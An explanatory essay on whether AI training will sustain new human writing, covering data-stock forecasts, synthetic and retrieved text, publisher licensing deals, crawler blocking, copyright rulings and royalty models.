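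In their theory, each piece of writing is an imperfect estimate of the best answer to a question. It contains the writer's own error and an error that many writers share, such as a common misconception. When a developer trains a model on thousands of pieces, the individual errors largely cancel out, but the shared error remains however many pieces there are.

Dai and colleagues divide writers into innovators, whose work hardly depends on the shared error, and rank-and-file writers, who rely on AI. The better the AI becomes, the more the second group relies on it, and the more strongly the shared error affects their work. The AI then trains on what they write. If the innovators leave, the AI's precision (a measure of how close its answers come to the best ones) can never rise above

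[−σ² + √(σ⁴ + 4λ ÷ β²)] ÷ 2λ.

Here σ² is the variance the shared error would have without AI, β is how strongly that error affects each writer, and λ is how fast the variance grows as the AI improves. If σ² and β are both 1, the limit is close to 1 when λ is almost zero, 0.5 when λ is 2, and about 0.33 when λ is 6. There would be a limit even if writers ignored AI, because they share some errors anyway, but relying on AI lowers it.

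A little original work can make the AI much more precise. When λ is 2, adding one unit of innovators' work to an unlimited supply from the rank and file raises the AI's precision from 0.5 to about 1.28. But the market may not supply that unit. Dai and colleagues assume that the developer cannot tell the two kinds of writer apart and must pay them all the same price. As rank-and-file work accumulates, each additional piece becomes almost worthless to the developer, so the price falls for everyone. If there are nine rank-and-file writers for every innovator, the price falls to at most a tenth of what original work could be worth to the developer. Experts with better-paid alternatives may then stop contributing when their work is most valuable.

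This differs from the collapse in Shumailov and colleagues' experiments because the developer receives fresh human contributions throughout. A detector would miss the problem if a writer consulted a chatbot and then wrote every sentence herself. The theory assumes that data lose value with age, so old data help only for a while.

The weakest part of Dai and colleagues' argument is the assumption that shared error grows in proportion to the AI's precision. A more precise AI makes smaller mistakes, so people who copied it would become more alike but also more accurate. The curse holds only if heavier reliance adds more shared error than the AI's improvement removes. This seems more likely for style, opinion and choice of subject than for facts that people can check.

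There is some evidence that people's work is becoming more alike. Baumann and colleagues cite research by Doshi and Hauser, who found that generative AI made individuals' work more creative but reduced the variety of the work as a whole. Baumann and colleagues also cite evidence that language models are influencing the way people speak. Neither finding shows that people now share more errors, which must be true for the theory to hold. Researchers could test this by comparing the mistakes in human writing on subjects where AI use spread early with those on subjects where it spread late.

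## How much future models need newly written human text

Developers might need newly written text to expand training data beyond the text that already exists, to keep models up to date, or to cover subjects that nobody has written about yet. If people wrote half as much, the total amount of text would still grow, but more slowly, and models would know less about recent events unless they could look them up. But if a reporter never writes the article that would have explained why water charges rose, other text cannot make up for it.

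### The 300-trillion-token forecast

The best-known estimate of how much text exists comes from Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI. Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Will we run out of data?*, put the useful stock of public human text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90 per cent range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. A token is about 0.8 of an English word. They expected the largest language models to use the whole stock between 2026 and 2032, most likely in 2028.

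The estimate starts with the roughly 510 trillion tokens on web pages that Google indexes. Villalobos and colleagues thought developers could use 10 to 40 per cent of web text without making their models much worse. Training on the same text several times is equivalent to having two to five times as much of it. If a fifth of the text is usable and repetition triples the effective amount, 510 trillion tokens become about 306 trillion.

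In 2022, Epoch forecast that developers would run out of high-quality text by 2024. It revised the forecast after other researchers found that carefully filtered web pages could train models better than collections of books and scientific papers, and that repeating text in training did little harm.

The largest training sets held about 10 trillion tokens in 2024 and had been growing about 2.4-fold a year. At that pace they would have reached about 58 trillion by 2026. Published figures are well below that. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports more than 32 trillion tokens, *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) 23.8 trillion, *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) 17 trillion, *Motif 3* (2026) 12.5 trillion and *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) 8.2 trillion. The companies with the strongest models keep their figures secret, so the largest training sets may be bigger than these.

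### Which text is scarce

Beam, a model that the developer Reflection built mainly for coding and reasoning, shows where the shortage lies.

| Text used to train Beam | Different tokens (trillions) | Tokens in training (trillions) | Average number of passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| English web pages | 5.5 | 8.3 | 1.5 |
| Web pages in other languages | 1.7 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| Code | 3.6 | 8.4 | 2.3 |
| Science, technology and mathematics | 2.7 | 5.7 | 2.1 |
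| Other | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Total | 13.7 | 23.8 | 1.7 |

Reflection started with 245 billion raw web pages but still wanted more good technical writing. It trained on its code and technical text more than twice, but had more text in other languages than it chose to use.

The small number of tokens left from so many pages suggests that good text is scarcer than Epoch thought. Epoch estimated that Common Crawl held 130 trillion tokens. If 10 to 40 per cent were usable, that would leave 13 to 52 trillion. Reflection kept 13.7 trillion from all its sources, including code and scanned documents. But it was selecting for a particular kind of model, and another developer might have kept more.

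Developers can also find more usable text in existing web pages. Standard web-page filters would have discarded 80 to 88 per cent of the technical web text that Reflection kept, about 1.8 trillion tokens, because they misclassify mathematics and code as low-quality writing.

### Diminishing returns

Each extra token improves a model less than the one before. Suppose every tenfold increase in text halves a model's avoidable errors. Going from one trillion tokens to ten trillion would then remove half of these errors, but adding another nine trillion would remove less than a fifth of the remainder.

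By the same arithmetic, a slower flow of new text would matter little if all text were alike. If the stock is 1,000 units and writers add 50 a year, in the middle of Epoch's range for the growth of the web, it will reach 1,500 units after ten years. If writers added only half as much, as in the middle case of the earlier forecast, the stock would reach 1,250 units, and the model would make about 6 per cent more avoidable errors.

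Developers can also keep improving models for a while without more text. Under the usual scaling rules, a developer who uses 100 times more computing power needs ten times more text to get the full benefit. Epoch calculated that if the stock of text stayed at 300 trillion tokens, developers could still improve models by making them larger. The gain could be as large as 100 times more computing power would normally bring, and after that progress would level off.

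Training on more text has disappointed at least once. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, xAI trained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, but testers did not find it markedly better than smaller rivals such as GPT-5. xAI may have used less efficient training methods, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the data.

### How quickly text goes out of date

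The most quoted evidence that additional data quickly lose value comes from a field experiment in *The Editor and the Algorithm* (Peukert, Sen and Claussen, 2024). On randomly selected visits to a large German news site, software chose the fourth article on the home page, using the reader's earlier clicks to predict what they would like. An editor chose the article on the other visits. According to the 2021 draft by Claussen, Peukert and Sen, readers who had visited about 50 times clicked on the software's choice 18.5 per cent more often than on the editor's. Further visits added little.

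In January 2018 a programming error stopped the software from receiving new click data for six days, during which its choices attracted 11 per cent fewer clicks than the editor's. The loss was smaller for readers with a longer history on the site. Peukert reports that the software's advantage had disappeared after a day and a half.

But the software could still choose among the day's news articles. It lacked the click data that recorded what each reader currently wanted. The experiment therefore shows how quickly knowledge of a person's interests goes out of date, but gives little guidance on how quickly a training set of articles or books does.

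Different kinds of text probably lose their value as training data at very different rates. Reports on share prices might lose about half their value each year, which would leave about 3 per cent after five years. Proofs in geometry might lose only about 1 per cent a year, which would leave 95 per cent. Medical advice and software manuals fall in between. Few measurements of these rates exist, so it is hard to say how much value a typical training set loses each year.

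Retrieval greatly reduces how much fresh text developers need for training. Motif 3's training text ends in March 2026, five months before its developers published their report. A user who asks about an event in June can still get a good answer if the system fetches an article about it. Beam can take in a million tokens at once, about 800,000 words, which is enough for the complete manual of a new programming language.

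Models that retrieve sources to answer questions still need someone to write the article or the manual. They can use one accurate article to answer millions of questions, so retrieval requires little new text, but that text has to be available as soon as people start asking about the subject.

### Books that a model has not read

The best evidence on text that has no substitute comes from Jia and Nagaraj's *Cloze Encounters* (2025). They took passages from 12,916 books, removed a character's name from each passage and asked language models to fill it in. About half the books were in Books3, a collection of some 195,000 pirated books that a programmer had assembled to train language models.

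Comparing books in Books3 with other books would mislead if pirates had preferred famous books, which models also know from reviews and summaries. Jia and Nagaraj therefore used publication year as an instrument for inclusion in Books3. The dataset came from a pirate library that was particularly active between about 2012 and 2020, so a book's publication year strongly affected whether it was included. The method assumes that publication year has no other effect on how well a model knows a book.

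A book's inclusion in Books3 raised accuracy by 21 to 23 per cent for OpenAI's GPT models and by 7 to 9 per cent for Claude, Gemini and the larger of two Llama models, but made no detectable difference for the smaller Llama. The gains were greater for less popular books, because a model can learn the names in a bestseller from other pages but may have no other source for an obscure novel.

*Piracy, Proxies, and Performance*, a critique by Matthew Sag, objects that the test measures memorisation. Recalling a character's name doesn't make a model better at summarising, reasoning or following instructions. Jia and Nagaraj accept that their test is narrow. Sag's objection is a good reason not to conclude that 195,000 books make a model a fifth better overall, but it doesn't weaken the finding that a model learns some things only from the text that contains them, which is the finding that matters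 for new writing.

A model also has to be large enough to retain what it is trained on. The smaller Llama gained nothing from Books3, and *DeepSeek-V4* describes a similar gap between its small and large versions on tests of factual knowledge. Rare text should therefore become more useful as models grow. DeepSeek already prioritizes scientific papers, technical reports and little-known cultural material when selecting training text.

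### Tasks with checkable answers

Since Epoch's forecast, developers have come to rely much more on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task, a program checks the result, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. *The Jagged AI Frontier is a Data Frontier* describes how a developer can take a bug reported on GitHub and run the project's own tests on the model's fix. The model can also write new tests, which is usually easier than fixing the bug.

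Reflection used 10,500 processors for four weeks on this kind of training, compared with 6,144 for just under four weeks of initial training on text. Beam made more than 100 million attempts and was still improving as Reflection added computing power. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) attributes essentially all the gains after initial training to generated tasks and practice environments with checkable results.

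Peukert argues that generated data are inherently limited because a model can only recombine what it has already seen. This argument is weaker for tasks whose answers can be checked, because a model can try an approach that appears nowhere in its training text and test whether it works. Reinforcement learning can therefore keep improving a model at mathematics and programming even if people write less about them.

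But it improves skills more than knowledge of the world. A model could solve a million equations without learning anything about a town council's budget. The tasks may also be too similar to developers' progress tests, which is one reason some models score well but disappoint users.

### Rewritten and translated text

Developers also get more out of existing text by having models rewrite it. Arcee's 20-trillion-token training mixture included more than 8 trillion generated tokens, of which about 6.5 trillion were rephrased web text. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes a similar mixture of human text, altered web pages, corrected solutions to existing problems, and tasks that models generated from scratch.

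Yu and Xiong (2026), in *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling*, trained small models on a tenth of the text that scaling rules recommend. They compared repeating this text with having another model rephrase it or turn it into questions and answers. They rewarded the rewriting model for staying faithful to the source and for producing text that the model in training had not yet learned. Rewriting substituted for 3.4 to 5.2 times as much new text as repetition did. For two of the three model sizes, it also beat training on the same amount of fresh human text.

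The tests covered common sense and general knowledge, and the largest model had only two billion parameters, so the gain may be smaller for commercial models. The rewriting model had also been trained on far more text than the models it helped train, and some knowledge from that text may have passed to them despite the rewards for faithfulness.

Even so, a small amount of human writing can be the basis for a lot of training text. *It's All Training* (2026) describes small models trained entirely on generated text based on about 50,000 Wikipedia articles. This method can restate the articles' contents in many ways, but it can't add a fact that none of them mentions.

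Translation has the same limit, because a page translated into Nepali teaches a model how to say something in Nepali but not what people in Nepal would have written about. Translated text can still help. For *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), Nvidia translated English documents into twelve Indian languages and found substantial gains when text in these languages made up 10 per cent of the mixture, with diminishing gains from larger shares. Such text could be very useful for a language like Nepali. *Arkios* (2026) estimates that all the practically available public text in Nepali comes to about 4.18 billion tokens, some 1,300 times less than the English web text in Beam's training set.

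### Commissioned writing and private text

Developers could pay people to write. Epoch calculated that ten million people typing 40 words a minute for eight hours every day would produce 70 trillion words in a year, about as much as Common Crawl holds, and would cost hundreds of billions of dollars in wages. People generally can't write good prose that fast, so good writing in that quantity would cost more.

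Paying for a particular kind of text is much more realistic. At $600 each, the cost of the water article, a developer could commission a million local investigations for $600 million. At 1,000 words each, they would add 1.25 billion tokens, or about 0.005 per cent of Beam's training text. They would do almost nothing for the model's general ability, but could supply most of what it knew about the places they covered.

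There is far more private text. Epoch estimated that social media platforms and messaging apps each hold about a quadrillion tokens, but that using all of it would delay running out of text by only a year and a half. Using it would also seriously violate its writers' privacy, and competing companies control different parts of it. Chatbot conversations are easier for a developer to use, though they tend to record the user's problem better than its solution.

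### Local reporting, lived experience and taste

None of these substitutes works well when the information is known only to people who have not written it down. Neither checkable tasks nor rewriting can reveal what the water company has not published. An AI agent could read the company's accounts and might even send it questions, so some reporting may no longer need a human writer. But an agent would probably struggle to learn what an engineer tells a reporter she has known for years. A developer could pay for that reporting, as the newspaper used to.

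Models also need new accounts of first-hand experience. A model can use older accounts to write a convincing description of life with an illness, but it can't learn what a new treatment feels like until patients describe it. Patients may now tell a chatbot instead of posting on a public forum, which leaves the information with one company.

Changes in taste are easier to observe, since clicks show what people choose each day. The German experiment shows how useful such data can be, and how quickly they need replacing. But clicks reveal preferences only among articles, jokes and songs that already exist. They are also a poor guide to sudden changes. When German athletes won Olympic medals or coalition talks turned unexpectedly, readers clicked more on the editor's choices than on the software's.

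## Licences, crawler blocks and court rulings

Some AI developers already pay for text. Rob Kelly, a podcaster who once ran a magazine company's licensing business, has logged 99 such deals, according to The Media Copilot's *What 99 AI licensing deals reveal about the future of publishing* (2026). They range from a little-discussed $100 million deal between the New York Times and Google to a recent one between OpenAI and the reviews site Yelp.

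In AdNews' *AI licensing isn't a life raft for the publishing industry* (2026), Scott Purcell, co-founder of the independent Australian publisher Man of Many, cites a tally of some 50 publisher deals since 2023, worth about $3 billion in total. Most of that money goes to a few dozen global brands. Purcell thinks a mid-sized independent publisher could expect a few hundred thousand dollars a year at best, and says the AI companies are not getting in touch.

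New deals may be getting rarer. In June, Tobitt (2026) described a growing list of deals in *Who's suing AI and who's signing*. In October, Pachal (2026) thought the big agreements were slowing down, and *AI answers run on a library nobody is paying for* quoted a publishing executive who said talks with AI companies had almost stopped.

Writers often get little of the money paid to license their text. Reddit sells access to its users' posts, reportedly for about $60 million a year from Google alone, and pays those users nothing. Book authors have done better. In 2024 HarperCollins offered some nonfiction authors $2,500 a title for three years of use in training, and each author could refuse.

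### What a deal adds to a publisher's income

The best-known deal is between OpenAI and News Corp, which owns the *Wall Street Journal* and *The Times* of London. It is reportedly worth up to $250 million over five years, and Purcell notes that part of this comes as credits for OpenAI's technology. Tobitt reports that Meta has since agreed to pay News Corp up to another $50 million a year.

News Corp's revenue in the year to June 2025 was about $8.45 billion. The OpenAI deal adds about 0.6 per cent to that, and the two deals together add 1.2 per cent. News Corp also publishes books and runs property websites, and its newspapers bring in only about half of its revenue, so the deals add at most about 2.4 per cent to its income from journalism. At the supply elasticities found in film, between 0.05 and 0.79, that much extra income would lead to between 0.1 and 1.9 per cent more new work. Amazon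 reportedly pays the New York Times $20 million to $25 million a year, slightly less than 1 per cent of the Times's revenue.

Kelly argues that revenue is the wrong comparison because a licence costs a publisher almost nothing to supply, so the income is nearly all profit. He thinks $50 million a year could exceed what most of News Corp's publications earn. That sum would pay for about 83,000 articles at $600 each, the cost of the water article. But under a fixed annual fee, an extra investigation would earn the publisher nothing more from the developer until the contract came up for renewal.

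### Paying for use in answers

Payment for retrieval can give a publisher a reason to commission the next article, and the market is moving towards it. In 2024 the great majority of announced deals included training, but by Kelly's count training is now the emphasis in only 40 to 50 per cent of deals. Reach, which publishes the British newspapers the *Mirror* and the *Express*, has a deal with Amazon that pays according to use. Google and Microsoft are testing similar schemes.

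The price matters as much as the method. In the earlier example, a model answered 20,000 people's questions about water charges. At the displacement rate implied by Agarwal and Sen's experiment, the newspaper loses 2,200 readers and $66, so it would need about a third of a cent per answer to make up the loss. Pachal reports that Exa, which crawls the web and sells the results to AI developers, charges $1 for 1,000 pages of full text, or a tenth of a cent per page. Even if Exa passed on everything it charged, 20,000 answers would bring the newspaper only $20.

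Even if developers paid more per use, they could pay for only a few uses. Pachal cites research by the marketing company AirOps on more than 548,000 pages, which found that only about 15 per cent of the pages ChatGPT retrieves appear in its final answers. If the newspaper were paid only for those, it would have 3,000 paid uses and need 2.2 cents for each. Pachal points out that uncited pages also shape answers. ChatGPT, for example, draws heavily on Reddit to understand a topic but seldom credits it.

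Some publishers would rather have AI companies send them customers than pay them fees. Yelp's deal puts a button in ChatGPT's answers that lets someone looking for a plumber request a quote, which gives Yelp a potential customer. Kelly expects the New York Times to settle its lawsuit against OpenAI on similar terms, by selling subscriptions, games and recipes inside answers. Such deals suit companies that sell something besides text, but they would do little for a blogger with nothing to sell.

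### Why sellers have little leverage

When American judges decide whether unlicensed copying is fair use, they consider, among other things, whether it harms the market for the work. A developer that buys licences gives them evidence that such a market exists. Smith's testimony describes a message, found during a lawsuit by authors against Meta, in which an employee warned that licensing a single book would leave the company unable to "lean into fair use strategy".

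Owners also have little bargaining power over a developer that is prepared to take their text without permission, and competition between developers makes the problem worse. Smith says Meta used pirate sites partly because it believed its rivals were doing the same. A developer that paid for text would have had a cost that the others avoided.

Lawful alternatives to licensing can be cheap too. Anthropic bought printed books, cut off their bindings and scanned the pages, and a federal judge ruled in 2025 that this was fair use. If other courts agree, a developer that can buy a novel for $15 and scan it for $5 has no reason to pay much more than $20 for a licence to train on it.

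Articles on the open web cost even less. Purcell found the data company Bright Data selling scraped news articles at $250 per 100,000, or a quarter of a cent each. At that price, Man of Many's archive of more than 10,000 articles, which cost millions of dollars to produce, would be worth about $25. The price of a copy is a poor measure of what a model gains from the article, but a developer can always buy at that price, so negotiations over an ordinary archive start there.

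Resellers of this kind have grown quickly. Pachal (2026), in *Publishers finally have AI buyers but no say in the price*, cites an estimate that their market is worth about $1 billion, and writes that very little of it reaches the newsrooms that produced the text. One reseller, Parallel, raised $100 million in April 2026 at a valuation of $2 billion. Its customers include software and law-technology firms that might otherwise have had to deal with publishers directly.

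Publishers have started services to collect payment on behalf of many sellers, but these have achieved little so far. Purcell's company has a deal with one of them, ProRata, for half of the revenue from its answer engine. As far as Kelly knows, ProRata has not yet paid its publishers. Kelly thinks medium-sized publishers are in the worst position, because large ones have lawyers and small ones mostly want readers to find them.

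### Blocking crawlers and charging them

A publisher can improve its position by making its text harder to take. The oldest method is robots.txt, a file in which a website lists the pages that automated programs may collect, though compliance is voluntary. Google argues that training on public web pages should stay legal without a licence, but that responsible developers should obey such files (Brooker, 2026, *Google accepts need for 'new value exchange' with publishers*). A publishing executive told Brooker's outlet, Press Gazette, that AI companies had ignored his site's file and scraped the site more than 12 million times in three months.

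Google lets sites use a control called Google-Extended to keep their pages out of the training of its models. The control does not cover AI Overviews, which have relied on the same crawler as Google's search engine, so a newspaper that blocked that crawler would also disappear from search results. In January 2026 Britain's competition authority proposed that Google let publishers keep their pages out of AI Overviews without losing their place in search.

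Network companies can enforce a publisher's refusal to be crawled. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for a large share of the world's websites, announced in July 2025 that it would block AI crawlers by default on new sites. It also let site owners charge crawlers, which had to accept a quoted price before receiving a page. TollBit had offered this kind of toll earlier, and its technology is now on more than 7,000 publishers' sites. In July 2026 Cloudflare changed its system to pay publishers when their text contributes to an answer. Its first partners were two small firms, Ceramic.ai and You.com.

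People Inc., the American magazine publisher, sees tens of thousands of bots a day and admits 38 of them. It can block the rest only if it recognises them. The *Financial Times* found that a single trial account tried to open about a million articles in eight hours from 700,000 internet addresses. On most websites, that traffic would look like many separate readers. DataDome, which sells protection against bots and so has an interest in the subject, found that scraping grew by 185 per cent in a year.

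Courts may make blocks more effective. Mills (2026), in *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist*, reports that Canadian news publishers sued Anthropic in October 2026, alleging that it had copied their articles and got around their technical protections. US law treats breaking a digital lock as a separate wrong from copying, so a developer could lose on that claim even if a judge excused the training.

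Blocking can also reduce traffic to publishers' sites. Purcell cites an analysis in which publishers that blocked all AI crawlers had about 23 per cent fewer visits, though some of the lost visits were by the crawlers. *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI*, the study of hiring and page content described earlier, estimated that visits by people fell by about 14 per cent for large publishers. This is probably because a site whose pages don't appear in AI answers loses the readers who would have followed links from those answers. Purcell therefore recommends blocking crawlers that collect text for training and allowing those that fetch pages for answers that credit the source.

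Readers lose more when a publisher puts its pages behind a login or a paywall. Someone who finds the water article through a search and is asked to subscribe will probably leave. Fewer residents then learn why their bills went up, though the newspaper has still paid for the reporting.

Developers also lose when sites restrict crawlers. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre and colleagues, 2024) examined the robots.txt files of sites in C4, a widely used set of web text for training models. In about a year, the share of text that was fully restricted rose to 5 per cent across the whole set and 28 per cent among its best-maintained sources.

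### What American judges have said about incentives

Three US rulings bear directly on whether copyright owners can demand payment for training. They disagree about which losses a court should count.

| Case | Text and its use | Outcome | Competition from new AI works | Lost licence fees for training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Bartz v. Anthropic*, 2025 | Books, to train a chatbot | Training was fair use; keeping pirated copies was not | Not a harm that copyright prevents | Not counted |
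| *Kadrey v. Meta*, 2025 | Books, to train language models | Fair use, on the evidence these authors offered | Could decide a case if authors prove it | Not counted |
| *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS*, 2026 | Summaries of legal rulings, to train a search tool | Not fair use | Not at issue, since the tool wrote nothing new | Counted |

In *Bartz*, Judge William Alsup found that training Claude on books was highly transformative, meaning that it used them for a new purpose. The authors objected that Claude could produce a flood of competing books. Alsup answered that they might as well complain that teaching schoolchildren to write well produces competitors. On this view, copyright protects authors from copying but not from rivals who learned from their work.

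Alsup also found that Anthropic had wrongly taken millions of books from pirate sites, which led to a $1.5 billion settlement. Associated Press' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026) reports that the settlement covers more than 482,000 books at about $3,000 each, and that authors or publishers have claimed 91 per cent of them. The judge who gave final approval in July 2026 rejected arguments that the sum was too small, according to Reuters' *US judge approves Anthropic's $1.5 bil. settlement of copyright lawsuit* (2026).

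For an individual author, $3,000 is substantial, even after lawyers' fees and the publisher's share. A 2023 survey by the Authors Guild, an American writers' organisation, found that the median full-time author earned $10,000 from books in 2022. But the payment is for the piracy of existing books. Authors would get no such payment for a new book that Anthropic bought and scanned, which Alsup's ruling allows. The settlement therefore gives developers a strong reason to stop using pirate sites but does little to encourage authors to write more.

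Judge Vince Chhabria decided *Kadrey v. Meta* two days after Alsup's ruling, in the same federal district. He rejected the comparison between training a model and teaching schoolchildren to write, because one person with a language model can produce countless books in a fraction of the time people need to write them. Chhabria wrote that developers who train on protected work could "dramatically undermine the incentive for human beings to create things the old-fashioned way". This argument, known as market dilution, doesn't require a generated book to resemble any particular book in the training set.

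Chhabria expected the harm to vary. AI-generated romance and spy novels could take many sales from ordinary human-written ones, but would hardly affect a famous author's sales. They could also keep the next Agatha Christie from being noticed.

Meta still won because the 13 authors barely argued market dilution and offered no evidence of it. An author who sued today could cite Chakrabarty and colleagues' evidence that human-written novels have been earning less, though Meta could reply that the number of human-written books has not fallen. The author would also have to show that the flood of AI-written books depends on training with unlicensed copyrighted books, since a model trained only on licensed and out-of-copyright books might also write passable romances.

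Alsup and Chhabria agreed that authors cannot count lost licence fees for training as harm when arguing against fair use. The objection to counting them is serious, because every unlicensed use costs the owner a possible fee, so an owner could defeat any fair use defence by saying that the user should have paid.

The appeals court in Philadelphia seems to have taken a different view in September 2026, in a case about ROSS Intelligence, a start-up that built a legal search engine. Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Upholds Thomson Reuters' Landmark Win in AI Training Lawsuit* (2026) describes the ruling as the first of its kind by a US appeals court. According to Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026) in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, a contractor for ROSS wrote about 25,000 practice questions with sample answers, taking many of the questions from the short summaries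 that Thomson Reuters adds to rulings on its Westlaw service. ROSS used the questions and answers to teach its program which passages answer a lawyer's question. It advertised the product as a rival to Westlaw, and some law firms switched.

The court held that the summaries were original enough for copyright and that ROSS's use of them was not fair. According to Mills, the opinion found that the market for licensing such summaries to train AI "is rapidly developing", even though Thomson Reuters had so far used them to train only its own products. Skadden's *Court Reverses Itself in AI Training Data Case* (2025) explains that the lower court had also counted harm to Thomson Reuters' right to sell its data for training against ROSS. Judge Stephanos Bibas, who wrote that decision, reasoned that copyright encourages people to build good legal research tools and entitles them to payment.

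If other courts take into account a licensing market that is only beginning to form, each new licence will make it harder for developers to claim that they can train without paying for the text. That would strengthen sellers, but it would also give developers another reason not to sign the first deal.

The judges stressed that ROSS's tool, unlike generative AI, returned existing passages and wrote nothing, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*. In *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, written for the Copyright Alliance, a group of copyright owners, Madigan (2026) expects the reasoning to apply to generative AI as well. *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026), from Authors Alliance, a group that favours wide access to writing, calls the ruling a disservice to fair use. The decision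 binds federal courts in only a few eastern states, and most of the suits against chatbot developers are in California and New York.

The US Copyright Office sided partly with copyright owners in its 2025 report on training, concluding that some training would be fair use and some would not. In its view, copying large amounts of protected work to produce competing material goes beyond the established limits of fair use, especially if the developer obtained the work illegally. It accepted market dilution as a harm, while acknowledging that no court had yet ruled on it, and thought lost licence fees should count as harm where a licensing market exists or is likely to develop. But it advised Congress to let voluntary licensing grow before stepping in. Judges may consider the report but do not have to follow it.

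In the New York Times' case against OpenAI and Microsoft, the Justice Department told the court that training on publishers' articles is fair use, though it conceded that an output reconstructing an original work might not be. Documents from the same case support the newspaper's claim of market harm. Pachal quotes Nick Turley, OpenAI's head of ChatGPT, as writing that its products "are largely substitutive, period". This is an insider's opinion and does not measure lost readers, but it is hard to reconcile with the argument that chatbots do not harm the market for journalism.

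### Europe, Britain and India

Article 4 of the European Union's 2019 copyright directive lets anyone copy works for automated analysis, including commercial AI training, unless the owner objects. The exception covers only works the developer can lawfully access, and owners of online text must object in a machine-readable form, such as an instruction in the website's code. The AI Act also requires developers of general-purpose models to have a policy for respecting these objections and to publish a summary of their training text.

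Opting out of the EU's copyright exception for text and data mining lets owners refuse the use of their work, but they earn money only if a developer then wants to buy. A blogger who has never heard of the rule has in effect given permission for free. Opting out also does not affect copies that developers lawfully made earlier. In November 2025, however, a Munich court ruled against OpenAI over song lyrics that its models had memorised, holding that the exception does not cover storing recognisable works in a model.

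In a March 2026 resolution, the European Parliament called for fair payment to copyright owners and for AI developers to list the works they use. It rejected a flat fee for permission to train on everything, and preferred voluntary licences that groups of owners negotiate for each sector. The resolution is not binding, because only the European Commission can propose a law.

Britain's existing copyright exception covers only non-commercial research, so a developer that copies protected works in Britain to train a commercial model needs permission. In December 2024 the government proposed a European-style opt-out, which would let developers train on works unless the rights holders objected. Musicians and authors campaigned against it. In the government's online questionnaire, 88 per cent of respondents wanted developers to need a licence in every case, and 3 per cent backed the proposal. Respondents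 chose to take part, so the figures show how strongly creators objected rather than what the public thinks. In March 2026 the government said that it no longer had a preferred option and needed more evidence before changing the law.

Stricter British rules might not bring British writers much income, because developers can train elsewhere. Getty Images dropped its claim over the training of the image generator Stable Diffusion, which had taken place abroad. In November 2025 the High Court held that the finished model was not an infringing copy, because it did not store the pictures.

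In December 2025 an Indian government committee proposed a statutory licence that would let developers train on any work they had lawfully obtained, with no right for owners to refuse. Once developers earned money from a model, they would owe royalties as a share of revenue, at a rate set by a government-appointed body. A single organisation would collect the royalties and distribute them to owners, including those who belonged to no collecting society. Nasscom, the Indian technology industry's association, dissented and asked instead for a copyright exception that owners could opt out of. Parliament would have to amend the Copyright Act before any developer owed a royalty.

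## Payment rules that would sustain new writing

India's proposed royalty is a statutory licence, one of four rules that lawmakers and economists are weighing. The rules differ in how much existing text they let developers use and in whether anyone pays for new text.

| Rule | What developers may train on (the stock) | What encourages new writing (the flow) |
|---|---|---|
| Exception | Everything they can lawfully reach | Nothing |
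| Exception with opt-out | Everything except works whose owners object | Nothing, unless an owner who objects then sells a licence |
| Opt-in licensing | Only works whose owners agree | Fees that owners and developers negotiate |
| Statutory licence | Everything | A royalty that a public authority sets |

Most owners never make a choice, so the default largely determines how much text developers get. In a large public set of web images that Peukert cites, about 2% of owners had opted out of training and about 0.07% had opted in. A small number of owners, such as stock photography sites, account for most opt-outs, so the works removed are not a random sample.

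Cooper, Martens and colleagues (2025) write in *The Law and Economics of Generative AI and Copyright* that licensed works are probably also unrepresentative, and warn that exclusive deals direct new text to the largest AI companies. Such a deal may pay for new writing but keep it from every other developer.

### The smallest royalty that keeps text fresh

Peukert compares the four rules with a model that combines freshness, μ, with coverage, the share of the stock that developers may use:

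value of AI = coverage^2.88 × stock × μ^m.

With an exponent of 2.88, an AI that loses a tenth of the stock loses about 26 per cent of its value. As before, m is the weight users give to up-to-date material.

Under a statutory licence, AI firms pay a share of their sales into a fund for creators:

fund = (1 − share spent on running costs) × royalty rate × AI sales.

In the earlier example, a stock of 1,000 units needed 50 new units a year and writers supplied 40. Suppose the ten missing units are articles that cost $600 each. The fund needs $6,000 to pay for them, so it must collect $6,667 in royalties if running costs take 10 per cent. If AI sales are $100,000, the royalty has to be about 6.7 per cent of sales.

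With a lower royalty, the stock keeps losing value. A higher one raises user prices and running costs without adding to the AI's value, because μ cannot exceed one. Peukert concludes that a regulator should aim slightly high, since a small overpayment does little harm while any underpayment directly reduces freshness.

### Who gains and who pays

Peukert fills in the model mainly with American data from 2025. The economists Brynjolfsson and Collis offered people money to give up AI, and estimated from their answers that it was worth about $97 billion a year to American users beyond what they paid. The table gives the yearly results in billions of dollars. The figures marked "about" follow from Peukert's formulas and totals.

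| Rule | Users' gain | AI firms' profit | Creators' gain after costs | Running costs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statutory licence | 96.7 | 2.3 | 0.003 | 0.2 | 98.8 |
| Licensing, equal bargaining power | 54.9 | 1.3 | 32.2 | 3.8 | 84.6 |
| Exception | about 77.9 | about 1.9 | 0 | 0 | 79.8 |
| Exception with opt-out | about 72.1 | about 1.8 | 0 | 0 | 73.9 |
| Licensing on the best terms for creators | 25.0 | about 0.6 | 43.0 | 5.0 | 63.6 |

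The statutory licence ranks first because it lets developers use all existing text and collects just enough money to keep that text up to date with new writing. The opt-out ranks below the plain exception because it reduces the text available to developers without paying for new writing.

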